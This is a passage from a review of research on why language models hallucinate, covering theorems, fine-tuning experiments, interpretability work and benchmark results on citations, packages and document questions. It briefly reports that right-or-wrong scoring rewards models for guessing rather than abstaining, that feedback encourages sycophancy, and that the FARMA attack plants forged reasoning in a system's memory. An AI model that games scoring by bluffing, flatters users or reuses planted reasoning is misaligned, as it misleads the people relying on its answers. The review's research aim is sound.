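Here s is the singleton rate (the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer), m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, m at 364 and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate stays within a small margin of 19.9%, so the minimum cannot be much higher. Later experiments have largely supported the relationship.

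The singleton result fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It doesn't explain invented references, the error that has embarrassed more lawyers than any other. Authors and publishers want people to see their work, so a typical paper appears on web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, yet models have been notorious for citing papers that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala concluded that such errors are not statistically necessary and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause.

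### Poor models

Kalai and colleagues offer a second explanation for cases like this, that the model is badly suited to the task or hasn't learned it well. Their clearest example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". But in both cases its only input is "out of", so it makes the same prediction and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

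The general version of the main theorem replaces the misclassification rate with the lowest rate that any model in the same family could achieve. If even the best model in the family can't distinguish valid text from errors, every model in the family will write errors.

Counting letters is a modern example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model reads tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. A better method was enough to fix the error because the word was in the question and the answer required no rare knowledge.

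Kalai and colleagues briefly list other sources of error. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, make mistakes on questions unlike those they trained on, and can't solve problems that are too hard for any computer, such as breaking strong encryption.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds for any model, including one that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

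Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring by accuracy alone affects rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If a point had been deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have scored −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. A program that always abstained would have scored 0, higher than both.

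Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. An examiner who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t should give one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. If the penalty is L, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which equals t when L is t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for guessing at three levels of confidence.

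| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The *Nature* version gives the correct value of 3.

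Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals: state the penalty in the question, and apply it in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses will each win under some scoring rules and lose under others. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust when it abstains and do best under all of them.

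In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring with no instructions, the precaution reduced errors compared with the models' ordinary answers, but it also reduced accuracy in all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the precaution raised every model's score, with GPT-5 going from 0.18 to 0.30.

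The precaution also helped when the question included a rule that errors carried no penalty, but this comparison is less impressive than it looks because it tested a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense under that rule, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so stating the penalty for an error evidently wasn't sufficient to make them cautious.

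Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing certainly earns a higher average score than abstaining. It is much less certain that this explains why today's models hallucinate, because that depends on how strongly benchmark scores influence training. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive not to abstain as causes but don't separate the two empirically. Better training data or search would help most if ignorance causes most errors, but if the incentive does, a model could learn much more and still guess when it didn't know the answer.

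### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a function from questions to answers that a computer program can carry out. They assume a "ground truth" function that gives the one correct answer to each question, and say that a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different answer.

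Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table shows the idea with three models, each answering three questions with a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The correct answers in the bottom row are Model A's answer to question 1, Model B's to question 2 and Model C's to question 3, each increased by one. Every model therefore has at least one wrong answer. The same method works for an infinite list of models and questions. A stronger version chooses each correct answer to differ from those of all the models listed so far, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

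The proof is sound, but Xu and colleagues construct its ground truth specifically to contradict the models. The theorem doesn't show that models must get birthdays or doses wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and they give more natural examples of tasks that models fail for lack of computing time, such as listing every string of n characters made from two letters, which means more than a million strings when n is 20. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability, which would include nearly everything in a factual draft.

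Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates. It would consist of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and would answer "I don't know" to anything else. Xu and colleagues accept something close to this, writing that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. But their formal definition counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Much of the dispute results from this definition. A system can't answer every possible question correctly, but it can avoid false answers by declining some questions.

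Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a different objection, that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than a theoretical limit on computation.

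That seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it offers little reassurance about actual models. The proof assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so "enough" data may mean examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about what happens when the training text contains less than that.

### Innovation

The singleton result leaves open whether a model could stop hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, where every training statement is true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that the reverse also nearly always holds, whether or not the model is calibrated.

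One argument assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that a model cannot tell which of the statements absent from its training data are true. If the model spreads its probability over many of these unseen statements, nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates on a few, it has no good reason to pick the true ones. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand can be true, then with at least 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

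Das and Srivastava showed that a larger training set doesn't change this. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's guarantee weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that a large enough one would eliminate hallucination. A model can still avoid hallucination by repeating only statements from its training text, but then it can't write anything new. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work that found a similar trade-off, in which a model that generalizes beyond its examples either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output.

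Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The fraction of new sentences in the output closely tracked the fraction that judges rejected. The judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each sentence could be a review, so the test measured whether the output made sense rather than whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern models. They add that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

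### How the theorems apply to factual drafting

Nearly every sentence in a summary of a new laboratory report is an innovation in this sense, because the report wasn't in the training text. Das and Srivastava's assumptions, which would make nearly all of these sentences false, don't hold for drafting because the model has the report in its input, while their framework has no input. If the report gives the NOAEL as 15 mg/kg a day, the input provides strong evidence for that value over 50, even though neither statement appeared in training.

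The singleton result likewise concerns recall. It applies when a drafter asks a model for a rare fact without supplying a source, such as the date of an obscure court decision or the half-life of a little-studied drug. It also suggests that if a template calls for a NOAEL and the source report doesn't give one, a model that fills the field anyway is guessing at an arbitrary fact and will usually be wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring makes such fabricated values more likely because it rewards models for filling gaps.

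Copying 15 as 50 differs from an error of recall because the correct value is in the supplied source. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that errors against a source must occur, because if a person can check a sentence against the source, a system can too, and can discard the sentence if it fails. They note that OpenAI reported a greater reduction in these errors than in errors of recall. Misstated values therefore belong with the errors caused by poor models. The general bound still applies to them, but it is only as strong as the lowest misclassification rate the model family can achieve. For reading a number from a page, that rate is presumably close to zero, in which case the bound doesn't imply that any errors must occur. It can't predict how many wrong doses a draft will contain, but it gives no reason to accept them as unavoidable. A better model or a separate check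 might remove most of them.

These theorems also count errors in a way that suits short answers better than long documents. Kalai and colleagues treat a response with one falsehood the same as a response with fifty, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. A 200-page summary with a single wrong unit therefore counts as an error. Like Huang and colleagues' types, the theorems don't count omissions. A developer could reduce the error rate in every one of these theorems by training a model to leave out whatever it was unsure of, but a reviewer would then have more omissions to catch, along with fewer false statements.

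## Experiments on what causes hallucinations

The theorems predict errors from assumptions, whereas an experiment can show what causes them in a particular model. The most convincing experiments are interventions, in which researchers change one suspected cause, hold everything else fixed and measure whether the errors change. Huang and colleagues sort the suspected causes into data, training and inference (when a trained model writes its output). *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) still uses these groups. The table gives the kind of evidence for the main causes.

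| Group | Suspected cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts that appear rarely in the training text | Intervention, in small or old models |
| Training | New facts in fine-tuning | Intervention, in several models |
| Training | Rewards for agreeing with the user | Mostly correlation |
| Inference | High sampling temperature | Mostly correlation |
| Inference | Early errors that later text builds on | Intervention in one kind of attack, otherwise correlation |
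| Inference | Weak attention to the supplied text | Indirect |

### Rare facts

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model incorrectly names the hemoglobin gene, instead of the PAH gene, as the cause of phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder. They attribute such errors to how seldom the relevant facts appear in training text, and cite studies in which models did better on subjects with more documents about them. But this relationship is a correlation, and obscure subjects could be harder for other reasons.

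In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. Kalai and Vempala's theorem permits a rise this gradual because it makes an allowance for miscalibration, which also grew.

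Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. These models predate ChatGPT but are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Again, fewer one-off facts led to fewer hallucinations.

The theorem also allows a badly calibrated model to hallucinate less, so the researchers tried to make models overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Hallucinations by the smallest model, T5-Small, fell by about 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving under ordinary training. But repeating examples late made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. Most current language models share GPT-2's design rather than T5's, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to how they would respond.

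The measure of hallucination also suits free writing better than drafting. A model that can choose whom to write about can avoid errors by choosing the people it describes most accurately, but someone who asks about a particular drug needs an answer about that drug.

Two other causes that the survey traces to training data look dated. Huang and colleagues list knowledge that is too recent, but this matters less now that models can search the web or read a supplied document. They also list copyrighted material and give the example of a novel published the previous year. A model trained before the novel came out couldn't have learned its ending, whether or not the novel was copyrighted.

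### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it worse at recalling facts it has already learned. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers were new to the model. A fact counted as new if the model had answered incorrectly in all 170 attempts, using ten different prompts.

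The model learned new facts slowly. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the new facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. Of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right, a model trained only on new facts answered 95.6% correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on facts it already knew well stayed above 98%. Removing the new facts from mixed training sets prevented most of the damage from long training, which is good evidence that the new facts caused it.

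In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the training set contained no new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with similar ones. To distinguish between these explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. Two intermediate kinds had city-like names with parts replaced by random characters. The table gives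 the results for 10,000 new places of each kind. Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
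| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, the loss was 39 points when the places had city-like names and at most 4 when they had random identifiers. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Interference fits these results best, because a habit of answering regardless or a lack of storage would have done the same damage with either kind of name.

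Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of the damage by adding a penalty for drifting away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model. This cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The problem was also milder with ordinary training material. After fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below where it started. They didn't test drug names, but many drug names share syllables, so a company that fine-tunes on its own compounds has some reason to check whether the model still answers correctly about others.

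Human feedback is a suspected cause of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Huang and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and reward models were biased toward sycophantic responses over truthful ones. This bias gives models an incentive to be sycophantic, but the finding doesn't show how much sycophancy the incentive causes. A related claim is that rewards favor answering over abstaining. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and company reports, describes the experiment still missing for this claim, which is to train copies of one base model with different rewards and keep everything else the same.

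### Evidence from inside models

According to Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning typically forces a model to complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty. This describes early chat models better than recent ones, which often decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies part of the mechanism behind these refusals using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Some of these components indicate whether the model recognizes a person or a film. Changing their activity could make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't. The paper found these components in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning adapted an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

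Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Components that lead to a refusal were active by default when a user asked a question, and components for familiar names suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name didn't activate the familiar-name components. When the researchers switched those components on, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

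This may explain some invented references, which the singleton theorem doesn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. The familiar-name components were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently learned to recognize his name but not which papers he wrote. A well-known drug could pose the same risk if the user asks for a detail the model never learned. The evidence comes from intervention, but covers only a few prompts in one model. The changes also had to be large compared with the components' normal activity, and switching on the unfamiliar-name components wasn't enough to stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan.

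Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that in six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict with 70–84% accuracy whether the answer to a quiz question was wrong. Accuracy was 56–68% with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The researchers then multiplied the activity of the predictive neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and to abandon a right answer when the user objected. The neurons also predicted errors in base models, which had not been trained on human feedback. This hints that feedback isn't the whole explanation for sycophancy.

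*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) later reported that switching off such neurons in three models changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. The experiment measured wrong answers on 200 questions per subject area. Its result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, who measured how readily models gave in to users rather than how often they got facts wrong. But the two results suggest that these neurons are more useful for predicting factual errors than for preventing them.

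### Temperature, early errors and longer reasoning

Huang and colleagues cite studies that link a higher sampling temperature to more hallucinations. But a low temperature doesn't guarantee a right answer. For 17% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues classified, greedy decoding never gave the right answer but sampling sometimes did. One question was about the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. Greedy decoding gave answers such as film director and actor, while sampling produced musician and journalist. Some of sampling's right answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question got 160 sampled answers and only ten greedy ones.

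Early errors can also spread into later text. In a case Yu and colleagues describe, a model gave the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, made three more mistakes of the same kind, and then used the wrong remainders in later multiplications. It is much harder to tell how often one error causes another, because a difficult question can cause both. Yu and colleagues' direct evidence came from an attack called FARMA, which plants forged reasoning in a system's memory for it to reuse. This shows that systems can reuse forged reasoning, but not that such reuse is common in ordinary drafting.

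The evidence on attention is even weaker. Huang and colleagues cite studies that found models focus on nearby words, and infer that a long response can drift from its source. They also list the softmax bottleneck, which limits the probability distributions a model's final layer can express. They don't estimate how many hallucinations it causes, and it seems the least useful item on their list for explaining a wrong dose.

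A reasoning model can make or catch an error at each step it writes before answering. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for evidence that improving a model's reasoning makes it less accurate on facts. They found no matched comparison in which a single change had both effects.

Existing comparisons give mixed results. In one study of 12 pairs of systems, all four that combined fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while the three that used reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of the sets. Another study found more hallucinations in long answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, than in answers from selected counterparts. In both studies, the systems differed in other ways besides reasoning, including their training data. When researchers gave the same model more computation, it recalled more facts.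 The training recipe may therefore matter more than the length of the reasoning.

### Numbers

Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas was an intervention on how models split numbers into tokens, but it tested addition rather than copying.

When a model copies a value from a source, it can substitute one it remembers. Huang and colleagues describe a milder version of this, in which a model summarizing a news item about a Dr. Kim adds that he is from South Korea, an association from its training data. Gao and colleagues tested a direct conflict by giving models text with false claims about familiar subjects, such as Marie Curie. They counted answering from the text as a fault, though in factual drafting it is usually correct. Turning down the neurons they had linked to hallucination generally made models follow the supplied text less. A developer who did this to reduce hallucinations might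 therefore get more drafts in which a typical value from memory replaces an unusual one in the source.

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, studied how well models handle numbers that they have in front of them. They took vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, from the hospital records of 200 patients. They presented each patient's measurements as structured data, in sentences with a fixed pattern, and in wording borrowed from real clinical notes. The questions covered four tasks:

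- retrieval, or finding the value recorded at a given time
- arithmetic, such as calculating mean arterial pressure
- comparison, such as finding when a value first fell below a threshold
- aggregation, or counting the records that meet a condition

The numeracy study reports a total of 1,624 questions, but the numbers for its four tasks add up to 1,424.

They tested 17 models, counting Qwen3-8B twice because they ran it with its reasoning mode off and on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, first with structured data and then with note-style text.

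| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 99.6 → 90.4 | 94.7 → 82.7 | 71.3 → 59.6 | 76.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 100 → 87.9 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 94.3 → 77.3 | 76.6 → 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 → 92.1 | 79.2 → 73.0 | 63.4 → 40.5 | 41.8 → 30.8 |
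| MedGemma 4B | 97.5 → 90.8 | 71.3 → 68.8 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 15.9 → 15.4 |

Even these models, mostly small and none of them new, could nearly always find a single value in structured data. They did much worse when they had to look across many records. Nearly all of them had the most trouble finding the first time a value dropped below a threshold, which requires tracking both the order of events and the direction of the comparison. A drafter who asks for a summary of when a patient's blood pressure became too low is giving the model much the same task.

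Small differences between the formats mean little, because some of the note-style text contains mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 samples of it by hand and found mistakes in four. GPT-5 missed only three of the 240 retrieval questions in that format. Faulty notes could explain all three misses, but not the drops of more than ten points in comparison and aggregation.

The reasoning mode helped Qwen3-8B most with comparison, where it raised accuracy on structured data from 71.3% to 94.3%. This makes one cause listed in the survey look partly outdated, namely "reasoning failure", in which a model has the necessary facts but can't combine them. But with reasoning on, the model got six fewer retrieval questions right in the note-style text. That difference is too small to prove that reasoning harms copying, but it gives no sign that more reasoning helps.

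MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, scored 1.6% at comparison on structured data, while Gemma scored 63.4%. The low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, since the task required an exact date and time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning can damage numeracy, and several other medical models also did worse than the general models they were based on. However, one of the largest gaps is hard to interpret because the general model ran in reasoning mode. Two medical models trained on step-by-step reasoning did better than their base model at comparison on structured data. Comparing finished models can't isolate what in the fine-tuning caused the damage.

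To test how the source's wording affects errors, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed sentences at a time and repeated the aggregation questions. Replacing "blood pressure" with "BP" and leaving out units caused most of the errors, especially in combination, while changing the punctuation or the order of the measurements made almost no difference. They suggest that full names and units help a model match each number to the right measurement. They advise clinicians to write out units, especially where the text also uses abbreviations.

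## Benchmark tests of how often models hallucinate

Hallucination rates on benchmarks range from zero to more than half, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than the models. Some benchmarks test recall with factual questions that come without a source, so the model can use only what it learned in training. Others supply documents and measure whether the answers stick to them. The two kinds of rate aren't comparable, and the second is more relevant to someone drafting from a folder of laboratory reports.

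### Recall without a source

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested recall in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. In March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent references on each of ten topics, with web search switched off and instructions not to invent anything. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references and found inaccuracies in 165 (55.0%), including 85 (28.3%) that matched no publication. Among the other 80 inaccurate references, 35 had a serious fault, such as the wrong journal or year, and 45 had only a minor one, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number.

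The share of nonexistent references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. About half of the invented references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with a quarter of the rest, so a missing identifier is a weak warning sign. But three invented references had an identifier that resolved correctly. The researchers used the models' ordinary web pages to reflect real clinical use, but most clinicians would presumably leave search on and would probably see far fewer invented references.

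Programmers face a similar problem with packages, ready-made software that they install by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and fill it with malware. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an earlier test of 2024 models on five newer ones, collecting nearly 200,000 responses in April 2026. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages the newer models mentioned didn't exist. The commercial models of 2024 had averaged 5.2%, and the best of them had a rate of 3.59%, about the same as the best of the newer models.

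Across all five models, the hallucination rate was 2–3% on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and about 5% on questions written by a language model. Earlier versions of the study used outdated package lists and counted some correct code as wrong. When Churilov checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

Refusals also lower the rate per response, because a response that names no package can't contain an invented one, but they leave the rate per mention unchanged. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the rate per response by the share of prompts the model answered.

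| Model | Prompts refused | Invented, per mention | Responses with an invention | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, at 2.15%. Its per-response rate is lowest mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. When refusals are excluded, it ranks third. A refusal may well be better than an invented package, but a buyer who sees only the 2.15% won't know how many prompts the model refused.

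Some benchmarks also choose questions because models get them wrong. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 1,500 questions in Arabic, tried them on several models and kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations. They then added some untested questions, bringing the total to 827. A set like this is good for comparing models, but hallucination rates on it will be well above what an ordinary user sees.

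### Answers from supplied documents

Roig (2025) built the RIKER benchmark, described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, by filling a database with invented people, properties and companies, then using templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the facts were known before the documents were generated, a program can score every response without a human or an LLM judge.

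About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the documents. They ask about people the documents never mention, or about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The right response is "unknown" or "not applicable", and anything more specific is a fabrication. A very similar situation arises when a template calls for a NOAEL that the study report doesn't give.

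Roig tested models with 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents and concluded that most fabricated more as the context grew. The paper's results support this less clearly than its wording suggests. Of the 11 models tested at all three lengths, nine fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 128,000, some only slightly, but just four fabricated more at 200,000 than at 32,000.

The likely cause is the shortest test, which had only about 11 unanswerable questions. The same paper describes a larger test of ten models, with four sets of 150 unanswerable questions. According to the paper's text, this test used the 128,000-token documents, but the reported token count works out to about 27,500 per question, which fits only the shortest documents. If the test used those instead, seven of the ten models fabricated more at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable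 questions that five of the models answered.

| Model | 32,000 tokens, small test | 32,000 tokens, larger test | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 7.9% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

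GLM-4.5's perfect score in the small test didn't survive more questions, and Qwen3-Next-80B's terrible one halved.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the effect of length. This much larger study tested 35 models with downloadable weights on more questions. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens and nearly three times that at 128,000. At 200,000 tokens, the rate exceeded 10% for all 11 models tested. Part of the rise may reflect which models dropped out, because the 200,000-token test didn't include GLM-4.5, which fabricated answers to fewer than 2% of unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens with the temperature at zero.

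The study also complicates the advice to use a low temperature. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced fabrication for most models. This finding conflicts with the correlations Huang and colleagues cite, and it comes from changing the temperature while keeping the model and questions the same.

Extracting information accurately and indicating when it is missing seem to be separate skills. In the larger 2025 test, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the answerable questions correctly, close to GLM-4.5's 96.7%, but it fabricated answers about eight times as often. A company that chooses a model by how accurately it extracts values could therefore get one that is prone to inventing missing values.

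DDR-Bench is closer to drafting because the model isn't given a list of questions. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a database and tools to search it, then let them report whatever they found important. One database held the hospital records of 100 patients, and another held annual filings from 100 US companies. The researchers sampled 1,850 statements from ten models and compared each with everything in the model's input. The hallucination rate ranged from 0% (GPT-5.2) to 7.95% (Qwen3-Next-80B) on company filings, and from 0% (five models) to 9.09% (MiniMax-M2) on hospital records. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.98% on company filings and 6.15% on hospital records.

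These rates cover only statements that were true but had no support in the data. The researchers wanted to know whether models were relying on memorized facts, so they didn't count wrong values as hallucinations. In some hospital cases, a search had cut off the patient's medication list, and the model added drugs that people with that condition commonly take. That would be a serious fault in a clinical note even if the guess was right. A separate review of 206 failures found models mistaking a downward trend for an upward one, an error these rates exclude.

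The samples were also small, averaging about 62 insights per model on each database. A model with a true rate of 3% would show no errors in a sample that size about 15% of the time. According to the paper's text, most models had a rate of zero and the rest stayed below 5%. However, none of the ten models had a rate of zero on all three databases, and two averaged more than 5%.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between tasks. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) turned their earlier idea of a reference world into a benchmark, *HalluWorld*, which uses simple game worlds where software records every fact. GPT-5.5 answered 5.0% of all questions wrongly, but its error rate was 0.4% on questions about things its input stated directly and 25.3% on questions that required it to predict what an action would cause. Copying a dose from a report is more like the first task, while explaining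 why a group of animals lost weight is more like the second.

The table puts these tests side by side.

| Test | Source supplied? | What counts as an error | Percentage of | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocritical care | No | Any inaccuracy | References | 23–73% |
| Neurocritical care | No | No such publication | References | 8–50% |
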